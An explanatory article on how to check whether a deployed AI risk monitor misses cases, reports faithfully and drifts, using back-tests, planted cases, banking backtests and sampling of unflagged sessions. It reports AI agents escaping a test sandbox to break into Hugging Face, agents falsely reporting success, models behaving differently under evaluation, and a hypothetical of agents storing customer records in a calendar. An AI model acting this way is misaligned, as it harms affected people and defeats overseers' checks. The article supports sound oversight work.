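# Checking whether a deployed AI risk monitor reports accurately: missed cases, faithful reports and drift

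## Why missed risks do not show up in a monitor's own results

An AI risk monitor examines cases and flags those it classifies as risky. A case may be a card payment, a chest X-ray, a social network post or one session of an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools). Some monitors are simple classifiers that output a score. Others are language models that read the case, or agents that investigate it and write up what they found. People usually get involved after the monitor flags a case. For example, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sends suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

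A reviewer who opens a flagged case and finds nothing wrong can count it as a false alarm. Nobody opens the cases the monitor didn't flag, so any risky ones among them go uncounted. The monitor's results therefore contain a fairly good record of its false alarms but almost no record of its misses.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes, who wrote about "verification bias" in medicine in 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients selected for a definitive test. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for a problem, formalized by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. With a risk monitor, that earlier decision is the monitor's own flag, so the monitor being tested determines which cases provide evidence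 about its accuracy.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for this. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the unchecked cases as missing data, and the correction depends on why they are missing. If the decision to check depends only on facts already on record, such as the monitor's score, analysts can give the checked cases extra weight so that they stand in for similar unchecked ones. If it depends on the true condition itself, for example because a clinician could already tell who was ill, the correction needs stronger assumptions. Either way, it requires some checked cases among those the monitor did not flag, so it cannot be made if nobody has checked any.

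### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work on algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. They use the standard four outcomes, which carry over to any monitor:

- A true positive is a risky case that the monitor flagged.
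- A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless case that the monitor flagged.
- A false negative, or miss, is a risky case that the monitor did not flag.
- A true negative is a harmless case that the monitor did not flag.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky (true positives divided by all flags). Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of truly risky cases that the monitor flags (true positives divided by true positives plus misses). The miss rate is one minus recall. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly risky. Only precision can be calculated from the flagged cases alone, because the other three require the number of misses.

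Coverage is the share of cases that a monitor examines. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitor of AI agents, which works from the local records of agentic tools such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. If an agent ran in a tool whose records the monitor does not read, the monitor would miss anything risky that the agent did. If a monitor examines half of all cases and flags 80% of the risky ones among them, its overall recall, the share of all risky cases that it flags, is about 40%, assuming that risky cases are equally common in the half it does not examine.

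The reference label is the judgement that counts as the truth when someone scores the monitor. Tang and colleagues use a clinician's reading of the patient's chart as the label. Their method assumes that the label is always right, which is doubtful in many fields.

Tang and colleagues also report that validators tend to read the whole flagged group, which is often small. The unflagged group can be orders of magnitude larger, so they read only a subset, or "sometimes none at all". Validators then often leave out sensitivity, or estimate it from a small convenience sample without allowing for how they picked the sample.

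### A month of one million sessions

Suppose a company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a month. The monitor examines every session and flags 2,000. Reviewers read all 2,000 and confirm 400 as risky, so everyone involved can see that the monitor's precision is 20%.

Recall depends on the other 998,000 sessions, which nobody has read. The table shows the recall under two guesses about them.

| | One unflagged session in 10,000 is a miss | One unflagged session in 1,000 is a miss |
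|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed as risky | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Misses | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Recall | about 80% | about 29% |
| Accuracy (share of all sessions classified correctly) | 99.83% | 99.74% |

A monitor with 80% recall is a useful safeguard, while one with 29% recall misses most of the harmful sessions. The flagged sessions are identical in both columns, so they can't show which recall a monitor has. Accuracy doesn't help either, because it barely differs between the columns. A monitor that never flagged anything would be more accurate in both cases, at 99.95% and 99.86%, because nearly all sessions are harmless.

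High precision also doesn't imply high recall. Li and colleagues tested Uber's system on a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It raised no false alarms and detected 67% of the attacks. An analyst who saw only its flags would have found no errors, even though the system missed about 14 attacks. The researchers could count the misses because they knew beforehand which tasks were malicious. They also report 97.2% precision in live use for a layer that blocks leaked credentials, a figure that can be calculated from the flags alone. Some misses can arise from the system's design. A lightweight first pass screens every event and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower agent that can inspect source code and company policy. If an attack looks like ordinary work in the first pass, it never reaches the agent that could recognize it.

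A tuberculosis project in Manila shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a screening tool is missing cases. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile screening site where software scored chest X-rays from 0 to 100. People who scored above a threshold or reported symptoms gave sputum for a laboratory test. The protocol called for no test for people with a low score and no symptoms.

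In July 2023 the project raised the threshold from 28 to 32. Among flagged people who took the test, the share who tested positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4%, so the software seemed to have improved when judged by flagged people alone. But cases found per person screened fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a drop of about 14%. Using earlier results, the team had estimated that the new threshold would miss seven of 340 cases, or 2%. The two periods covered different months and different people, so fewer people with tuberculosis may have come to the truck that summer. The software may also have given low scores to more people who had the disease. The team cannot tell without testing low scorers who had no symptoms. It reports sensitivities of 96% and 97%, but these cover only people who scored above the threshold, so they leave out anyone with tuberculosis who scored below it.

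dgdalisay, in *The Unverified Negatives*, calls this arrangement "asymmetric verification" and credits Marquez and colleagues (2025) with a measure of its scale: 40,486 people in the Philippines whom both the software and the symptom check cleared, and who received no confirmatory test. That is a count of unchecked clearances. How many of those people had tuberculosis is exactly what the programme's data cannot show. The essay adds a point about accountability that seems right: when a programme finds fewer cases than it expected, managers can blame other parts of the health system, and they have no data that would tie the shortfall to the software.

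Some missed cases do come to light on their own. Staff in Manila expected people the screening missed to come back if their illness progressed. But a diagnosis months later reveals the software's error only if someone looks up the old score.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Anyone who wants to know whether a deployed monitor can be trusted is really asking three things:

- Does the monitor miss cases?
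- Does its report match what it did?
- Has either of these changed since deployment?

Missed cases are a matter of recall and coverage. Whether reports are faithful becomes a question when the monitor is an agent that writes an account of its own work. Suppose the agent in the example reports that it reviewed all 1,000,000 sessions, but its execution log (the record of its tool calls and their results, which the surrounding software writes) shows that it opened 600,000. Its 400 confirmed catches are still real, but its claim about coverage is false, and so is any recall figure that rests on that claim. An agent can also describe its work with complete honesty and still be bad at spotting risk.

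Agents sometimes report a task as successful when it was not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests how well automated checks detect these "false successes" in runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each check selected the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious for human review. A simple text classifier caught 72% of the false successes this way, though half of its flags were false alarms. The strongest language-model judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, caught 13%. The result comes from one benchmark, and newer models have overtaken the judge, but it gives some reason not to assume that a second model reviewing the work will notice when the first has not done it.

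Drift is a change after deployment in the cases, in what counts as risky or in the monitor itself. It affects both how many risky cases the monitor misses and how faithful its reports are. For example, recall may fall from 80% in March to 50% by September because attackers have changed their methods or an engineer has replaced the underlying model. This can happen without any change in the number of flags.

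### What testing before release leaves open

Before release, developers test monitors on cases with known answers, so they can measure how often a monitor is wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports how often its filter for customer-facing agents wrongly approved a request or response. The rate was 4.7% on the paper's benchmark, compared with 25.0% for a generic language-model filter. In live traffic, a company can easily count the share of requests a filter lets through, but that share includes both harmless requests and risky ones the filter missed.

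Test scores also do not transfer directly to deployment. Precision depends on prevalence, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks set prevalence far above anything a deployed monitor encounters. The monitor in the left-hand column of the table flags 80% of risky sessions and 0.16% of harmless ones. Its precision would be about 99% on a test set with the same mix as Uber's benchmark, where about 14% of the tasks are malicious, but it is 20% in the month of a million sessions. Recall does not change mechanically with prevalence, but it can differ between the test and deployment if the risky cases in the test are easier or harder to spot than the real ones.

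The broadest account of these limits is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers deployed AI in general, and generative systems above all, but a risk monitor is itself a deployed AI system and faces the same difficulties. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. After release, the labels that would show whether outputs are correct are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" (Dolin and colleagues, quoted in the NIST report). Practitioners also told NIST that they struggle to detect when a model has become outdated.

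NIST (2026) draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into themes. The report gives the number of participants as more than 250, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is a careful collection of what practitioners and researchers say is hard, but it does not measure how often deployed monitors fail. Its main finding is that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring after deployment, but best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". When NIST released the report in March, it listed several open questions, including how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that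 humans validate.

### Four views of what counts as evidence

People have to vouch for a monitor before the methods for checking it are mature, and the evidence they trust tends to depend on their profession. Security teams, including Uber's, want to see the monitor catch known incidents and attacks that they have staged themselves. Statisticians such as Tang and colleagues want an expert to judge each case in a random sample of those the monitor did not flag. Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems tend to watch the monitor's inputs and outputs for drift, because confirmed outcomes come late or never. People who build and audit AI agents want to compare the agent's report with a record that the agent did not write.

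## The case for testing a monitor on known incidents and planted cases

Testing the monitor on 20 past incidents could show whether its recall was 80% or 29%, which the flagged sessions in the million-session month could not. If the monitor catches 18 of the 20, its recall almost certainly isn't 29%, provided the incidents are typical of the risky sessions nobody has found. That assumption is open to dispute.

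Security teams like this kind of test because they already know the cases are risky, so nobody has to do the expensive work of searching unflagged sessions for them. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built language-model "scanners", monitors that read transcripts of AI agents at work and flag flaws in the benchmark the agents are taking. The researchers calculated that a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed violations. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. At the 0.05% prevalence in the left-hand column of the earlier table, they would have to read about 200,000 sessions. A company that already has records of 100 incidents can skip the reading and pay only for computing time.

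Engineers can also repeat the test at any time. If they replace the model underneath a monitor, they can run the old and new versions on the same incidents and see which ones the new version no longer catches. With a language-model monitor, they should run each incident several times, because results can vary between runs. Mohl and colleagues ran one GPT-5.4 scanner repeatedly on the same transcripts, and its grades agreed at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They call this rate high, though they did not test it rigorously. Even at that rate, the scanner can catch an incident on one run and miss it on another by chance.

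### How to run a back-test

A back-test replays past cases whose outcome is known, and gives the monitor only what was available at the time. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the monitor. The tester writes down the model version, the prompt, the threshold and the data sources, and changes none of them until the scoring is over.
2. Collect incidents that came to light by other means, such as a customer's complaint, an outside investigator or a different security tool.
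3. Replay each incident using only the records that existed when it happened.
4. Record whether the monitor flagged the incident, and how long after the first risky action it did so.

The second step matters because a monitor will score well on incidents that it found itself. For example, one of Mohl and colleagues' scanners looked for tasks that did not make clear what form the answer should take. Human reviewers confirmed 20 such cases among the transcripts they read, and the GPT-5.4 version of the scanner had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. But the team had picked a large share of those transcripts because a scanner had flagged them. After correcting for this, the team estimated the scanner's recall at 25%.

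In the third step, for example, a tester replaying a card payment from March that the customer disputed in May first has to remove the dispute from the record. If the merchant was added to a list of known fraudsters in April, the tester has to use the March version of the list. If the monitor can search the web, the tester has to turn search off or limit it to pages from before the incident, or the monitor may find the news coverage.

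Average time to detection can mislead too, because it leaves out missed incidents. Suppose a monitor catches ten incidents, five within an hour and five after three days. If a new version misses the five slow ones, its average falls to under an hour and it looks faster. It is safer to report the share of all incidents that the monitor caught within an hour, a day and a week.

Testers should also run the frozen monitor on ordinary cases from the same period, since a monitor that flags everything will catch every incident. Mohl and colleagues combined two scanners, counting a flag from either one. For violations where the agent could get the answer without doing the task, recall rose from 70% for the more sensitive scanner alone to 75% for the pair, but the share of clean transcripts wrongly flagged also rose, from 16% to 20%. That may be tolerable for an audit of 1,081 transcripts, but at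 a million sessions a month it would mean about 200,000 false alarms each month.

### Hindsight leakage

Hindsight leakage happens when engineers test a monitor on an incident they already used to tune or train it. In the simplest case, they read about the incident, add a sentence to the monitor's prompt describing that sort of behaviour, and replay the incident, which the monitor now catches. This usefully confirms that the new sentence works on the old incident, but it is very weak evidence of the monitor's recall on future incidents.

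Leakage through training is harder to see. If a language model was trained after an incident became public, its training data may include accounts of that incident. In one transcript that Mohl and colleagues studied, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key belonging to a publicly known software vulnerability. The key appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tool results, so the model had apparently learned it in training. A monitor built on such a model might likewise recognize a famous incident from its training.

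Mohl and colleagues guarded against leakage by splitting their transcripts into two sets. They wrote and revised the scanners' prompts using the development set, froze the scanners, and then scored them on the test set. Two benchmarks supplied transcripts to both sets, but no task appeared in both. The scores differed considerably between the sets. One of the GPT-5.4 scanners did better on the test set, catching 70% of violations against 53% in development. But a scanner built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looked for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, fell from 98% in development to 44% on the test set, so its development score alone would have been badly misleading. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the test set included unfamiliar benchmarks and the 98% rests on only ten confirmed violations.

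The cleanest back-test of a deployed monitor uses a version that engineers froze before the incident. Often that version no longer runs, but testers can instead report recall separately for incidents before and after the last change to the monitor (including the last training of its underlying model). Suppose a monitor catches all 14 older incidents and four of six newer ones, or 18 of 20 overall. Its overall recall is 90%, but engineers may have seen the 14 older cases before they last changed the monitor. Recall on the newer incidents is 67%, and six cases are too few to conclude much more.

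A reserved set of incidents also becomes less useful with repeated use. Each time engineers look up which incidents the monitor missed and fix those misses, they are tuning the monitor on that set, so the testers need new incidents.

### How many known cases a recall estimate needs

Even without leakage, twenty incidents give only a rough estimate of recall. If a monitor catches 18 of them, its measured recall is 90%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%. The lower end is the recall at which a monitor would catch 18 or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the recall at which it would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

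| Incidents caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

A monitor with a perfect record on twenty incidents may still miss one risky case in six. The intervals in the table also assume that the incidents are independent. Twenty runs from a single attack, by agents using the same model on similar tasks, provide much less evidence than twenty separate attacks, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table suggests.

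Mohl and colleagues arrived at their figure of 100 confirmed violations through this sort of calculation. If a scanner's true recall is 85%, testing it on 100 confirmed violations gives an estimate accurate to within about 8.5 percentage points. The number of harmless transcripts doesn't affect that margin.

They aimed for 100 but fell well short, even though they had steered their reviewers towards transcripts that were likely to contain violations. The reviewers confirmed 62, 20, 19 and 10 violations across the four types of flaw, so the recall estimates are imprecise. For tool failures, where the estimate was based on only ten violations, the GPT-5.4 scanner's recall was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

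### How banks back-test their risk models

Banking supervisors have relied on back-tests since the 1990s, and theirs are probably the most developed. These back-tests check value-at-risk models, which forecast how much a bank could lose on its trading. A one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and a day with a larger loss is called an "exception". An accurate model should produce about two and a half exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

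Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, discussed the standard statistical test of whether the count is too far from what the model promised. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, sets out the formula. Let T be the number of days, x the number of exceptions, and p the promised exception rate, here 0.01. The observed rate is q = x/T. The likelihood ratio is then:

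LR = 2 × { ln[ q^x × (1 − q)^(T − x) ] − ln[ p^x × (1 − p)^(T − x) ] }

The first logarithm measures how well the observed rate fits the data, and the second measures how well the promised rate fits. LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. For an accurate model, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a supervisor who rejects models when LR exceeds 3.84 will wrongly reject about 5% of accurate ones.

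With 250 days and a promised rate of 1%, five exceptions give an LR of about 1.96 and six give 3.56, so the model passes. Seven give 5.50, so it fails. It also fails with no exceptions (5.03), because a model with none is probably overstating the risk.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model is accurate, however. Lopez cites Kupiec's own finding that the test has low power, meaning that it often fails to reject a bad model, even in moderately large samples. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital rules for banks, gives error rates for different cut-offs in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. If supervisors reject models at seven or more exceptions, they will accept a model with a true exception rate of 3%, three times what it should be, 37.5% of the time. Rejecting at five or more lowers this to 12.8%, but supervisors will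 then also reject 10.8% of accurate models. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both errors low.

The zones appear in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023. The multiplier scales the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The last two columns follow from the probabilities in the Committee's guidance.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model lands here | Chance that a model with a 3% exception rate lands here |
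|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 13% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 22% |

In the green zone, supervisors take no action. In the amber zone, they raise the capital requirement, but the Committee wants them to encourage the bank to present more information about its model first. A red result almost certainly means that something is wrong, and the supervisor applies the highest multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model. Banks must document and explain every exception.

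Counting exceptions does not show when they happened. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) treats the right number of exceptions and their independence over time as separate properties that need separate tests. Lopez notes that the likelihood-ratio test above cannot detect clustering, so a model could pass even if all its exceptions fell within one fortnight. A count of missed incidents has the same weakness, because 18 catches out of 20 is the same score whether the two misses were years apart or both happened last week.

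Back-testing works in banking because the bank learns its actual profit or loss every day. It can therefore check the model's forecasts for all 250 days, including the days the model rated as safe. The owner of a risk monitor has no equivalent record for the sessions the monitor cleared, and can check those decisions only against incidents that happened to surface.

The arithmetic still applies. Suppose a vendor promises a recall of 90% (a miss rate of 10%) and a customer tests the monitor on twenty incidents. If the monitor misses five, its measured recall is 75% and LR is 3.69, which is just too low to reject the vendor's claim. If it misses six, LR is 6.15 and the test rejects the claim. The chi-squared cut-off is only approximate with so few cases, but a test on twenty incidents is clearly lenient.

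The Basel rules also count a day as an exception if a bank can't compute its profit and loss or its value-at-risk for that day. Monitor owners could usefully copy this rule by counting an incident as a miss when the monitor crashed on it or never received the records, instead of dropping it from the test. Owners would then have no reason to leave out awkward incidents.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

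In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a small back-test of a monitor that was not running at the time.

The monitor is the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the agent attempts a tool call that requires elevated permissions, a second model reviews the call first, and the system then either asks the user to confirm it or blocks it. After the incident, OpenAI tested the second model on some of the rollouts involved (a rollout is one agent's complete run at a task). OpenAI reports that in "preliminary experiments", the model would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout".

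How good that result is depends on whether you count rollouts or actions. The reviewer caught most of the dangerous actions in each rollout, so it caught at least one in every rollout, which is a perfect score by that count. Counted by action, its catch rate could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all. The count by action matters more for a tool meant to stop individual actions, because any dangerous call the reviewer misses goes ahead. OpenAI doesn't say how many rollouts or actions the result covers, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't give the false alarm rate on ordinary coding work, so "preliminary" seems the right word for the result.

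The replay shows that the actions in those rollouts were not too subtle for a reviewing model to recognize, which suggests that part of the problem was where OpenAI had been running its safeguards. It also gives OpenAI real cases for testing later versions of the reviewer. If the reviewer had missed most of the dangerous actions in an incident everyone in the company had studied, that would have been strong evidence of a serious gap. Its success is weaker evidence, because hindsight may have helped.

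A replay can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, because nobody interrupted the agents in the recorded rollouts. If auto-review had blocked an early action, the agent might have given up or tried another route that isn't in the recording. The share of recorded actions that auto-review flags is therefore a poor guide to the share of harm it would have prevented. The rollouts also all come from one incident, so they are far from independent.

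OpenAI makes a bolder claim about a different monitor, which reads agents' actions and their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Time to detection is a valuable result to report, but OpenAI revised and greatly expanded this monitoring after the incident. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know whether engineers used records of the incident in the revision, and how the version from early July performs on the same records.

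### Planted cases

Real incidents are scarce, and a company with a good safety record may have almost none. Testers can therefore also construct risky cases and check whether the monitor flags them.

Testers can use a planted case offline or live. In an offline test, they add it to a set of stored records and run the monitor on the set. In a live test, they insert it into the stream of real cases, for example by having a test agent attempt to send a dummy password out of the company. The live test takes more preparation, because the act has to be harmless and someone must keep a list of the planted cases so that the company can call off the response in time. But it checks the whole chain, including whether the records reach the monitor at all. If the test is also meant to cover the reviewers' work, they shouldn't know which cases are planted.

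Suppose testers plant 100 risky sessions among the month's one million sessions, and the monitor examines 90 of them and flags 85. Its recall is 85% on all the planted cases, with an interval from 76% to 91%, and 94% on those it examined. Ten of the 15 missed cases are sessions the monitor did not examine, a coverage problem that changing the threshold will not fix. The testers must then remove the planted cases from the month's ordinary figures, because including them would raise confirmed catches from 400 out of 2,000 flags to 485 out of 2,085, and precision would appear to rise from 20% to 23%.

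Testers learn more if they also plant a harmless copy of each case that leaves out only the risky act. If the monitor flags both, it is reacting to something other than the risky act, perhaps an odd account name that the testers gave to all their cases.

Mohl and colleagues planted cases for their scanners by altering the agents' tasks, because the real transcripts in their development set contained few clear violations. To imitate a leaked answer, they gave the agent the correct solution in a system message, an instruction the operator supplies before the task begins. They then removed the message from the transcript so that the scanner saw only the agent's behavior. They kept other changes to the task small and created up to three variants of each violation for each benchmark, reusing designs across benchmarks where they could.

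Many agents ignored the leaked solution and did the task honestly, and some of them failed it with their own answer. The transcripts of those runs rarely showed clear signs of the leak. A tester who treated every planted leak as a risky case would have counted misses against the scanner that no reader of the transcript could have avoided. Planting a leak doesn't guarantee a risky case, so somebody has to check what the agent did before scoring the monitor on that run.

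When the researchers instructed agents to make their access to the answer obvious, for instance by announcing it, the scanners "almost always" flagged the run. The researchers considered these cases much less realistic. They used all the synthetic transcripts only to develop the prompts and excluded them from the scanners' final scores. This was cautious, and it partly explains why they had so few positives. A team that wants to publish a recall figure from planted cases can report it by type of case, so that readers can see how much of the total comes from the easy ones.

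Planted cases also work well for checking every week that a monitor still works at all. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began adding "automated probers" to its research systems to test regularly whether its controls are operating as intended. A prober that plants the same simple case every day will reveal within a day that someone has disconnected a data feed, though it will not measure recall.

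## The case for sampling what the monitor did not flag

Back-tests and planted cases cover only harms that someone has noticed or imagined, so a monitor can catch every case in both and still miss a kind of harm that nobody at the company has thought of. Suppose some agents have started saving customers' records in a shared calendar so they can find them in a later session. No tester has planted such a case and no customer has complained. If this happens in 500 of the month's 998,000 unflagged sessions, reviewers who read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions have about a 78% chance of opening at least one of the 500.

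Reviewers don't need to suspect calendars beforehand, but they do have to recognize the problem when they see it. A random sample is as likely to include an unfamiliar harm as a familiar one that happens equally often. Complaints can also reveal unfamiliar harms, but nobody knows what share of harms leads to a complaint, so reviewers can't use complaints to estimate the number of misses, as they can with a random sample. The tuberculosis project in Manila, for example, could have tested a small random sample of the people cleared by both the software and the symptom check.

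Reviewers would do better to draw the sample from the model provider's billing records than from a list supplied by the monitor. The billing records cover every session that used the model, including those missing from the monitor's list because their records never reached it.

### From a few misses to an estimate of recall

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find four risky ones that the monitor missed. They read one in every 99.8 unflagged sessions, so the estimated total number of misses is 4 × 99.8, or about 399. The monitor caught 400 risky sessions, so its estimated recall is 400 / (400 + 399), or about 50%.

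This is the simplest use of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952. If π is a case's chance of selection, then:

Estimated misses = the sum of 1/π over all the misses found

A miss with a 1% chance of selection enters one sample in a hundred on average and adds 100 to the estimated total when it does, so its average contribution is one. The same is true of every other miss, whatever its chance of selection, so the average estimate equals the true number of misses. This holds whatever the misses look like, as long as every unflagged case has some chance of selection and the sampler knows that chance.

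An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular month. Tang and colleagues give its variance for a simple random sample. Let N be the number of unflagged cases, m the number that reviewers read, and p the share of those that turn out to be misses:

Variance of estimated misses = N² × (1 − m/N) × p(1 − p) / (m − 1)

The term (1 − m/N) falls to zero as reviewers approach reading everything. When misses are rare, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many misses the reviewers find. They found only four, so the exact 95% interval is wide. It runs from about 109 to 1,022 misses, which means recall could be anywhere from 28% to 79%.

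### When the sample contains no misses

Reviewers may find no misses in a sample even when the monitor has missed some, so the resulting estimate of zero misses and 100% recall should not be trusted. If a share p of unflagged sessions are misses, the chance of finding none in a sample of n sessions is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the share of misses, which statisticians call the rule of three.

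Zero misses in 3,000 sessions therefore gives an upper bound of 0.1%. Across 998,000 sessions, that allows up to 998 misses, so recall could be as low as 29%. The worse of the two monitors in the earlier table has this recall, so even a sample of 3,000 with no misses barely begins to rule it out. Tang and colleagues use a stricter version that sets the chance at 2.5%, which would allow about 1,225 misses and a recall of 25%.

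The table shows how many sessions reviewers would have to read, without finding a single miss, to support a higher claim.

| Recall the company wants to show | Most misses it can allow | Sessions to read, with no misses found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 400 | about 7,500 |
| At least 80% | 100 | about 30,000 |
| At least 90% | 44 | about 67,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If the monitor misses 100 sessions, a sample of 30,000 will contain three of them on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. If the sample contains three, the estimated total is about 100 misses, with an interval from 21 to 292, which puts recall between 58% and 95%. A company can expect to find no misses in a sample of 30,000 only if its monitor's recall is much higher than 80%.

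### Why reviewers can't simply pool the cases they have read

Suppose reviewers have read all 2,000 flagged sessions and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones. Calculating recall by pooling these sessions tends to overstate it, because the pool includes every flagged session but only some of the unflagged sessions where the monitor missed a case.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 2,000 | 998,000 |
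| Sessions reviewed | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Risky sessions found | 400 | 4 |
| Risky share of those reviewed | 20% | 0.04% |
| Estimated risky sessions in the whole group | 400 | about 399 |

The monitor's estimated recall is about 50%, but it appears to be 99% in the spreadsheet, where the monitor flagged 400 of the 404 risky sessions. The spreadsheet includes every flagged session but only about one in 100 of the others, so it leaves out nearly all the misses. The four it includes represent about 400. This is the partial verification bias that Begg and Greenes described.

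Their correction applies the risky share in each reviewed group to the whole of that group:

Recall = (flagged share × risky share of flagged) / (flagged share × risky share of flagged + unflagged share × risky share of unflagged)

With the numbers in the table, this is (0.002 × 0.20) / (0.002 × 0.20 + 0.998 × 0.0004), which again comes to 50%.

The Begg-Greenes correction gives the same answer here as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, but analysts can also use it when the reviewed cases were not chosen at random, provided they assume that the reviewed cases in each group are typical of that group. If staff picked the 10,000 unflagged sessions because customers had complained about them, those sessions would probably contain a higher share of misses than the other unflagged sessions, and the correction would make the monitor look worse than it is. Analysts can adjust for this only if the complaints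 are on record and staff also reviewed some sessions without complaints.

Tang and colleagues avoid the assumption by choosing which patients to check. Clinicians read the chart of every patient the algorithm flagged, plus a random sample of the others. The investigators calculate how wide the confidence interval would be for various sample sizes, and use the smallest sample that is precise enough. For this calculation, they have to guess how many patients the algorithm has missed, which they do by adding up its predicted probabilities for the unflagged patients. A bad guess can make the sample too small, but it doesn't bias the result, because the final estimate doesn't use the predictions.

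The simulation covered 162 scenarios, each run 2,000 times with 3,000 patients. Pooling the reviewed charts overstated recall by 12.9 percentage points on average. It understated specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the algorithm left unflagged, by 38.1 points. Weighting the sample removed nearly all of this bias. Recall was still about half a point too high, because an unbiased count of misses doesn't give an unbiased ratio.

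They also tried the method on an algorithm that looks for breast cancer recurrences in Duke University Health System patient records. Reviewers had read all 3,336 charts, so the researchers could compare estimates from different samples with the algorithm's true recall, which was 63% for recurrences within three years. They drew 500 samples of 125 unflagged charts, and the average estimate was about 66%. But the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 45% to 87%, so a hospital that drew one sample could easily have been off by 15 points. And misses were fairly common at Duke, at about 1.7% of unflagged patients, compared with 0.1% for the worse monitor in the million-session month.

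### Looking harder where misses are likely

Most monitors give each session a score, and a session that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the unflagged sessions into groups, or strata, and sample each group at its own rate.

Suppose 18,000 unflagged sessions scored near the threshold, and reviewers read 1,000 of them and find five misses. Each session they read represents 18 in the group, so they estimate 90 misses in total. If the reviewers had drawn the 1,000 from all the unflagged sessions, only about 18 would have come from near the threshold, and they would probably have found no misses among those 18.

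That leaves 980,000 sessions with lower scores. Reviewers read 3,000 of those and find no misses. The best estimate is now 90 misses in total and 82% recall, but by the rule of three, there could still be about 980 misses among the lower-scoring sessions, which would put recall at about 27%. The extra reading near the threshold hasn't reduced this uncertainty.

This limit matters because the monitor's score reflects what the monitor can recognize. A session that it rates as somewhat suspicious will score near the threshold. The agents that save customer records in a calendar may score close to zero, along with hundreds of thousands of harmless sessions, and the only way to find those agents is to read many low-scoring sessions.

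Neyman allocation, the standard formula for dividing up the reviews, supports this. It gives each group a number of reviews proportional to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's miss rate. Suppose the miss rate is 0.5% for sessions near the threshold and 0.01% for low-scoring sessions. Sessions near the threshold are 50 times as likely to be misses, but out of 4,000 reviews the formula assigns only about 460 to them and 3,540 to the low-scoring sessions. The low-scoring group is so large that even a small error in its miss rate changes the estimated total number of misses a lot.

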